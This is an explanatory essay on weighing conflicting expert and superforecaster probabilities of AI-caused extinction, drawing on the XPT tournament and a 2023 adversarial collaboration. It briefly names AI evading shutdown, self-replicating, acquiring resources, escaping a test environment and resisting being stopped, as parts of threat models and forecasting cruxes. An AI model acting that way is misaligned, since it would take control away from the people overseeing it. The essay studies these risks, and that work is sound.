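# Trusting expert probabilities for rare catastrophes when forecasters disagree

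## Probabilities for events that have never happened, and who gives them

Specialists in a dangerous technology sometimes estimate the probability that it will cause a kind of disaster that has never happened. People with good records of forecasting other things often give the same disaster a far smaller probability. This pattern recurs for several kinds of disaster, and researchers have examined it most closely for human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who has to act on these estimates needs a way to decide how much weight to give each one, and so does a specialist who learns that the forecasters disagree.

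The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI read and argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, ended with a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100. The 11 sceptics, nine of whom had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, ended with a median of 0.12%, or roughly one in 830. AI has never caused such a catastrophe, so there is no past frequency to check these estimates against, and nobody can wait until 2100 to see who was right.

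### Credences and frequencies

An insurer who says that 1% of wooden houses burn down in a decade is reporting a count of houses. Some philosophers have held that all probabilities are counts of this sort. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the probability of an outcome is the share of actual cases in which it occurred. A coin that nobody ever tosses then has no defined probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defined probability through endless sequences of trials, accepted that a single person's "probability of death" therefore means nothing. By his standard, a probability of 20% or 0.12% about the fate of humanity this century is also meaningless.

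When people give a probability for an event that has never happened, they nearly always mean a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti tied credences to bets. Your credence in an event is the price, in dollars, at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone at 20% values the ticket at 20 cents, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 against. Someone at 0.12% values it at about a tenth of a cent, or odds of roughly 832 to 1 against.

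A bet on extinction can only be an illustration, because nobody would be alive to collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask what price a person considers fair, even if they would never trade at it. This preserves the definition, but forecasters no longer risk losing money if they name a careless price.

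The two groups can also disagree without either being inconsistent. De Finetti required only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and change in the prescribed way with new evidence. A person who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 20% and one who puts it at 0.12% can both meet these requirements. To prefer one of them, we need some link between credences and what happens in the world.

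### Calibration and scoring rules

One such link is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for every probability p that they use,

(number of events given p that happened) ÷ (number of events given p) ≈ p.

If a forecaster gives 10% to fifty separate events and five of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at 10%. If fifteen happen, those forecasts were too low. Each event can be a one-off, such as an election, because calibration is measured across the whole set of forecasts.

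Calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose it rains on two days out of four. Anna says 50% every day, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben says 60% on both wet days and 40% on both dry ones. His calibration is worse, because it rained every time he said 60%, yet his forecast was closer to the truth than Anna's every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cites the philosopher James Joyce on the weakness of calibration alone as a test.

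Scoring rules avoid the problem by marking each forecast against its outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the two standard ones. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Then

Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst);

logarithmic score = ln f, from 0 (best) down to minus infinity.

(Many authors drop the factor of 2 from the Brier score, so that it runs from 0 to 1.) Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 10%. If no flood comes, f is 0.9, the Brier score is 0.02 and the logarithmic score is −0.11. If the flood comes, f is 0.1, the Brier score is 1.62 and the logarithmic score is −2.30.

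Both rules are "proper", so forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If your credence in the flood is 10%, reporting 10% gives you an expected Brier score of 0.18, where lower is better. Reporting 1% raises the expected score to about 0.196, and reporting 20% raises it to 0.20.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat tiny probabilities differently. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 1% chance, another gave it 0.01%, and it happened. Their Brier scores are 1.96 and just under 2.00, almost a tie, although one thought the event a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. If a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens, they receive the maximum Brier penalty, but later successes can make up for it. Under the logarithmic rule the penalty is infinite, so no later success can. Karger and his co-authors recommend logarithmic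 scoring for work on existential risk for this reason. Neither rule can score a forecast until the outcome is known, so forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be scored yet.

### Base rates and reference classes

Without a score to go on, a forecaster can look at how often similar events have happened. That frequency is the base rate, and the past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. Starting from those cases is called taking the outside view, while working from the details of the case at hand is called taking the inside view.

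Every case belongs to many classes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or male non-smokers. Actuaries can manage this problem because they have enough data to narrow the class and still have thousands of people in it, but estimates of extinction risk depend mostly on the choice of class. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. Past technologies have caused no human extinctions, which gives a base rate of zero, while encounters between species give a high one, and neither record establishes which class AI belongs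 to.

The base rate depends as much on how the event is defined as on the choice of reference class. One common definition of a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether anything in recorded history qualifies. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over a few decades. A forecaster may therefore find a base rate of zero with the five-year window, but would count two cases in the past thousand years if the window were several decades.

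### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is someone who has ranked among the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Superforecasters earned the name mostly on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within months or a few years, so organisers could score thousands of answers. They are generalists, so one who gives a probability for an AI disaster may have no training in computer science.

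A domain expert is someone whom a study's organisers choose for knowledge of the subject, and this field has no standard test for who qualifies. In the 2023 collaboration, the concerned experts were recruited through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and from the wider effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. Two of the eleven sceptics were also domain experts, so not all domain experts share that concern.

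Neither superforecasters nor AI experts have a record of successfully forecasting extinctions. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, says there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long-range questions or events unlike those they have forecast before. AI experts are no better placed, because they get quick feedback on whether a training method works but none on forecasts of whether a civilisation will survive. Much of the extinction question also lies outside their expertise. For instance, forecasters who doubted the danger pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend the resources needed to kill them.

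In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that superforecasters would predict more accurately than specialists, and that specialists would be better at identifying early signs of a growing danger. Nobody has measured either group's skill at forecasting events as far off as 2100, so it is not known which group would forecast them better.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

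Researchers have asked about several different outcomes, and the probabilities are comparable only where the outcomes match. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a human population below 5,000.

Existential catastrophe is a broader idea. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which people could survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides it into three endpoints: the disappearance of all living humans, a collapse of civilisation that permanently removes the means of recovery, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. People might survive and even prosper under the third. The XPT's categories would not capture a permanent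 loss of control that killed no one, although it would be existential. They would count a disaster that killed a billion people as a catastrophe even if the survivors could rebuild, in which case it would not be existential.

Surveys often combine several of these outcomes in one question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Both figures include disempowerment, so neither is an estimate of extinction alone. The percentages attributed to well-known people are even harder to interpret. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists several, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that many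 have no time frame and that "doom" means different things in different estimates.

Much of an apparent disagreement can come from comparing probabilities for different outcomes. In the XPT, the AI experts' medians for 2100 were 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% for extinction, while the superforecasters' were 2.13% and 0.38%, as Hadshar reports. For the same outcome, the experts' medians are about six and eight times the superforecasters'. Comparing the experts' catastrophe figure with the superforecasters' extinction figure would give a ratio of more than thirty. The time span matters too. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2023 participants about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being along with extinction, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

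### Odds, log-odds and the discount

Suppose an expert and a panel have answered exactly the same question. A panel here is a group of forecasters whose separate estimates are reported as one number, usually the median. The expert's estimate is 10% and the panel's is 1%. If the expert decides to move halfway to the panel's estimate, the new estimate depends on how halfway is measured.

Measured in percentage points, the halfway point between an expert's 10% and a panel's 1% is 5.5%. Percentage points are a poor measure of distance for small probabilities, because two of them can differ by a large factor and still be less than a point apart. If the panel had instead given 0.001%, a probability a thousand times smaller, the halfway point would fall only to 5.0%.

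Log-odds give a better measure. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 10% is odds of 1/9 and 1% is odds of 1/99. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 for 50%, −2.20 for 10%, −4.60 for 1% and −6.91 for 0.1%. On this scale, the step from 1% down to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 50% down to 9%. Under the rules of probability, equally strong evidence also shifts the log-odds by the same amount from any starting point. For example, an observation that is ten times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.30 to the log-odds.

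Halfway between −2.20 and −4.60 is −3.40, which converts back to a probability of about 3.2%.

The discount is how far an expert moves from their own estimate towards the panel's, as a share of the distance between them in log-odds. With a discount d between 0 and 1,

new log-odds = (1 − d) × own log-odds + d × panel log-odds.

The table applies this to the invented example and to the two medians from the 2023 collaboration.

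| Discount | Own estimate 10%, panel 1% | Own estimate 20%, panel 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 25% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 0.45% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.12% |

An expert who applies a zero discount ignores the panel, while one who applies a full discount adopts the panel's number. Most of us apply a full discount to weather forecasts, believing the chance of rain is 10% when told so. The table shows that even a modest discount lowers an expert's estimate sharply when the gap is wide. An expert at 20% who moves a quarter of the way towards 0.12% cuts their estimate by more than two thirds.

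Log-odds are sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, but this also makes them sensitive to errors in those probabilities. If the sceptics' median had been 0.012% (one chance in 8,300) instead of 0.12% (one in 830), a 50% discount would have left the expert at about 0.5% instead of the 1.7% in the table. The result therefore depends a good deal on whether people can tell such small probabilities apart.

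## What experts and superforecasters said about AI extinction

Most of the evidence on how far experts and superforecasters differ about AI extinction comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects. In 2022, the institute used the XPT to collect both groups' estimates of several dangers. In 2023, it ran the much smaller adversarial collaboration, on AI alone, to find out why the groups disagreed.

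### The 2022 tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, though some accounts reverse the two numbers. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general, so only some of them specialised in AI.

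Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accurate forecasts. A few months before the XPT began, Karger and colleagues had argued that this format suits existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-run events can stand in for the long-run outcome. The XPT's organisers therefore also paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons for their forecasts and accurately predicted what others would forecast. Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then revised both over four stages while working in teams. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for experts and superforecasters to combine their specialist knowledge and forecasting skill by talking to each other, and so converge on good estimates.

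The table shows the AI medians alongside the totals for all causes, with the XPT's definitions of extinction and catastrophe. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% | 6 |
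| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all domain experts) | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% (all domain experts) | 9% | 2 |

In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, recalled the medians for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for extinction from any cause. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the 2023 project by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the same AI figures as the table.

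The superforecasters also considered AI a larger extinction risk than nuclear war or engineered pathogens. Their median probability of extinction was 0.074% from nuclear war, about a fifth of their figure for AI, and 0.01% from engineered pathogens. But they thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than one caused by AI, at 4% versus 2.13%. Their median for AI extinction by the end of 2030 was one in a million, though at least one superforecaster gave 10%, according to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

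### Where the groups agreed

The superforecasters and experts made fairly similar forecasts about the near future of AI. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts in 2030. The XPT report, as quoted by a reader in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, found that the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. These covered topics such as AI benchmarks and energy, where recent trends give everyone the same starting point. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

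Among the long-run dangers, the institute found that the gap between experts and superforecasters in percentage points was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. The contrast is weaker in ratios. The experts' median for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI extinction was about eight. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may have little to do with AI.

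When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Superforecasters' doubts that very capable AI would arrive in time can explain only part of the gap. The organisers tested this explanation by asking participants to assume that by 2070 there would be either artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, or an AI that transforms the economy. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 rose only to 1%, from 0.225% without the assumption in the same survey. (Their median in the tournament was 0.38%.) Even with this assumption, they gave a third of the risk that the AI experts gave without it.

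### Why few minds changed

Four months of discussion and payments for persuasion changed neither group's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, with little risk of embarrassment because the outcome was so distant. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants would be.

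The contrast between long-run and short-run forecasts is weak evidence for this account. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after it surpasses people would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain that way, but it does not show that the forecasts were wrong.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, then waited more than a week for replies, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A third commenter cited dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. On this view, the groups might have converged if fewer people had spent longer on fewer questions.

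### The 2023 collaboration

The institute tried this in the 2023 collaboration. It recruited sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%, so their estimates were certain to be further apart than those of typical experts and superforecasters. The project defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse in which, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

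The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. Every two weeks each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

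After eight weeks of argument, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Both shifts were very small. On the log-odds scale, the concerned median moved about 5% of the way towards the sceptics' starting point, and the sceptics' median moved about 3% of the way towards the concerned group's.

Some of that movement had other causes. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six credited the way governments and the public responded to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4, its leading model at the time. Only one mentioned a better understanding of a point under discussion, the record of extinctions after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned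 group was 2.4%, so the groups still did not overlap.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: poor engagement with each other's arguments, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer term, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants described the sceptics' case much as the sceptics did: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and people would have time to respond. The sceptics described the concerned participants' case about as accurately. They mentioned the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend),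 the commercial pressure to be careless, and instrumental convergence (the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown).

The researchers took this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main problem. They judged the match themselves by comparing the lists, and they accept that a person can summarise an argument without fully absorbing it. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood. Still, anyone who blames poor engagement has to say how much more engagement would be enough. In his interview, Karger asks whether 1,000 hours would have brought agreement and says he sees no evidence that it would.

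### Cruxes that resolve by 2030

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, events would settle much of the argument. Participants and organisers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the best ideas into questions about specific events, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. They asked each person how likely the event was, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

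The researchers then scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the crux event. A person's uncertainty about something with probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and greatest at 50%. The value of information is the expected fall in this uncertainty:

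H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))].

Dividing by H(P(U)) gives the value as a share of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens. For example, someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance might give the crux event a 35% chance, and expect to move to 28% if the event happens and 15.7% if it does not. That question has only 2.1% of the maximum value, but it would have ranked among the best for the concerned group.

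The median value of a participant's favourite question was about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure would fit, for example, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and whose favourite question is about an event with a one-in-five chance of happening. Their estimate would rise to 3.4% if the event happened and fall to 0.4% if it did not.

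The table gives group medians for some of the cruxes. Before the groups considered any of these cruxes, their median probabilities of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe estimate if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that leading AI models can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
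| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most careful specialists accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% |

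Apart from a question with a 2070 deadline, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have moved a little if superforecasters became more worried. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have moved at all if those researchers became less worried. One sceptic explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments were unconvincing now, it need not matter if they changed their minds. The question about alignment researchers would be expected to widen the gap between the two sides, because only one side would react to the answer.

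Some popular topics had very little effect on the estimates. The median person on each side would not have changed their estimate if they had learned that the American economy had grown by 4% a year, that the government required AI testing before release, or that AI had written successful apps and published review articles.

The individual numbers are rough. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions, and small changes in procedure could change the answers a lot. In a ten-minute exercise, the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe rose to 37% on the assumption that AI had caused escalating deaths. When people spent about an hour on the question, it fell to 17%. Either reaction is reasonable, since such deaths would show that AI is dangerous but might also provoke a strong response.

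### How a crux can close only 5% of the gap

The question about evaluators did the most to bring the sides together. Its full version names ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but also allows a similar group to make the judgment. The answer is yes if the evaluators conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating outside the laboratory.

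The researchers calculated the expected effect for every pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the median pair, the sceptic forecast 0.2% and the concerned participant 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more, while a "no" would narrow it to about 19. The pair's combined forecasts give a "yes" a 22% chance, so the gap would be expected to shrink by about one point. On the researchers' own measure, the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

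This result is an average over what people expected to happen, and the sceptics expected a "no", so it does not mean that evidence would hardly matter. A "yes" would have raised the sceptics' median for catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% and left the concerned group's median at 25%, closing about 40% of the distance between them in log-odds. A "no" would have closed about 2%, by lowering the concerned group's median to 22.8%.

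The expected effect is also small partly because of arithmetic. A consistent person's current credence equals the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 1% or higher. Any group with very low estimates will expect to learn little from almost any question, whether or not those estimates are right.

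The study also examined cruxes only one at a time. The researchers did not ask what people would believe if several surprising events all happened, which might change their views much more. Participants also disagreed about what a "yes" from the evaluators would mean. One sceptic said that the abilities might be barely present and that their discovery would prompt better safeguards. Some concerned participants would have worried less after a "yes", because the evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

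A second project by the institute found similar preferences with a different set of questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions from their answers. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. They valued questions about concrete harm most, and the top question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3% of the maximum value. Experts were more interested than superforecasters in whether researchers had solved alignment. The samples were small, and all the experts were worried while all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of worry.

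### The next thousand years

The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about when AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

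In follow-up calls and written answers, the sceptics explained why so much time might pass. An AI that does 95% of cognitive tasks may still need people for important parts of the rest, as happened with self-driving cars. An AI also needs physical abilities to control resources in the physical world, and these may lag behind its mental ones. Companies may also find powerful AI too expensive to use widely, or societies may decide against it. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 without deploying it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

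The groups' thousand-year estimates of 40% and 30% covered three bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the population halving because an AI pursued the wrong goals, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10. The table gives the medians by period.

| When a bad outcome from AI first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
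| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In his interview, Karger stresses timing, saying that both groups are worried but about different centuries. Widening the definition of a bad outcome does more to close the gap than extending the deadline. The groups' final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170. Counting the other bad outcomes by 2100 as well reduces the factor to less than five, and extending the deadline to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.3.

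Much of that agreement concerns harms that most people would survive. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being before 2100, higher than the concerned group's 2%. The groups remained far apart on mass death. The concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32%, while the sceptics' was 1%. For extinction that an AI brings about intentionally, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. The claim that the sceptics "nearly agree" about AI therefore doesn't support a high estimate of the risk of extinction this century.

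The groups also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower figure than anyone in the concerned group. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as proof of powerful AI, and others as proof that people had managed to control AI.

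### Worldviews beyond AI

The remaining explanation is that the groups approach the future differently in general. For example, one group's reference class was slow change, and the other's was the fate of other species. They also differed on which outcome required a long chain of events. The sceptics thought extinction needed many separate things to go wrong, while one concerned participant thought survival needed many things to go right.

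The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants were willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Their answers on the cruxes fit this difference. A theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 2% and left the sceptics' median unchanged. A demonstration of dangerous abilities would have raised the sceptics' estimates tenfold.

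Karger thinks the evidence supports the explanations based on long-term expectations and worldview, and counts against the other two. The case for worldview is only suggestive, because the researchers inferred it largely from what participants wrote about AI, and the same people might have reasoned differently about another subject. The XPT offers some independent support, since people who feared AI more also tended to fear pandemics and nuclear weapons more. The sceptics' low estimates did not mean they were indifferent to the risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

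### The estimates and the main crux in 2026

These estimates are old. XPT participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the collaboration ended in May 2023, when GPT-4 was new. An expert who treats 0.12% or 0.38% as the superforecasters' current view is assuming that they haven't changed their minds since.

The question about dangerous abilities remains useful because the sceptics said in advance how they would respond. A "yes" could come at any time before the deadline of 31 December 2030, but the concerned group must wait until then for the full reassurance that a "no" would give. An AI agent escaping from a test environment or resisting an attempt to stop it would bear on only part of the question, because a "yes" requires evaluators to conclude that leading models have all three abilities outside the laboratory.

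Incidents could still change the sceptics' estimates, since they said they found real demonstrations more persuasive than theory. The size of the change is uncertain, because people may not react as they predicted. Someone who thinks AI is harmless may have imagined a question only barely resolving "yes", and might be more alarmed if it resolved clearly. McCaslin and her co-authors propose checking, as their questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

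An expert can calculate in advance how much a "yes" from the evaluators would change their discounted estimate. Suppose the expert's own estimate is 20% and they apply a 50% discount. With the sceptics at 0.12%, the result is 1.7%. If a "yes" moved the sceptics to 1%, as the sceptics forecast, the same discount would give 4.8%, nearly three times as much, even if the expert's own estimate stayed at 20%.

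## Whether a small probability can be elicited and tested

In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, that will be evidence for the lower number, but too weak to change many minds.

### What survival would prove

An outcome supports one forecast over another in proportion to the probabilities they gave it. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% chance of no extinction from AI, and the experts' implies 97%, so survival favours the superforecasters by

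0.9962 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03 to 1.

After a century without a catastrophe, someone who had initially thought the two probabilities equally likely to be right would be 50.7% confident in the lower one. Even for the groups in the 2023 collaboration, whose probabilities were 20% and 0.12%, such a century would favour the sceptics by only 1.25 to 1.

Many independent questions would distinguish between the two groups' forecasts better than one. Suppose experts say 3% and superforecasters say 0.38% on every question. The likelihood ratios from independent questions multiply, so their logarithms add, and evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 20, or about 3.00. Each event that happens adds ln(0.03 ÷ 0.0038) = 2.066 in the experts' favour, and each event that doesn't happen adds ln(0.9962 ÷ 0.97) = 0.0267 in the superforecasters' favour.

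If 3% is right, the average gain per question for the experts is

0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 ≈ 0.0361,

and 3.00 ÷ 0.0361 gives about 83 questions. If 0.38% is right, the average gain for the superforecasters is

0.9962 × 0.0267 − 0.0038 × 2.066 ≈ 0.0187,

which gives about 160 questions.

These are averages, so a single test could still mislead by chance. With 83 questions and a true rate of 3%, there is an 8% chance that none of the events happens, and the evidence would then favour the wrong side by about 9 to 1.

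Nobody can collect 83 independent outcomes for human extinction. Organisers could ask about other rare events, but an expert might reply that skill at forecasting those is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

### Mistakes that a good record can hide

Most forecasting records contain few probabilities this low. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks throughout a career without anyone noticing. In their thought experiment, forecaster F knows and reports the true probability of every event. Forecaster G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure that F will outscore G, we would need on the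 order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score. G is wrong on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other events affects the scores far more than G's errors do.

The enormous numbers depend on the two forecasters answering different questions. If they answered the same questions, luck on the events where they agree would cancel out. Under the logarithmic rule, somewhat more than 100,000 shared questions would then be enough, or somewhat more than 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%.

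Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, and that result is about 20 times as likely under the true chance as under the 1% forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call such overestimates "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong for rare events in general but fair for ordinary forecasting records and for extinction.

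A fund that ignores a rare disaster can have an excellent record until the disaster happens. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to Tetlock and colleagues by practitioners in risk and insurance, points out that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable to extreme events in 2008.

### Odds against percentages

A forecast is also hard to interpret if a different wording would have produced a different number. Alongside the XPT, the institute surveyed educated members of the public about human extinction by 2100. When the question asked for a percentage, the median was 5%. Another version asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. Its median was about 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of about 750,000.

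*How important is the end of humanity?* (Coleman and Caviola, 2023) also reports a median estimate of 5% among Americans for extinction this century. But people may choose 5% because it is a familiar way to say "unlikely", in which case both surveys would share the same error.

The Forecasting Research Institute changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell from the survey which mattered more. Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about this. One thought the format alone would have a large effect, because people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with things like elections. Another suspected the examples, and suggested pairing rare examples with percentages and everyday ones, such as dice rolls, with odds.

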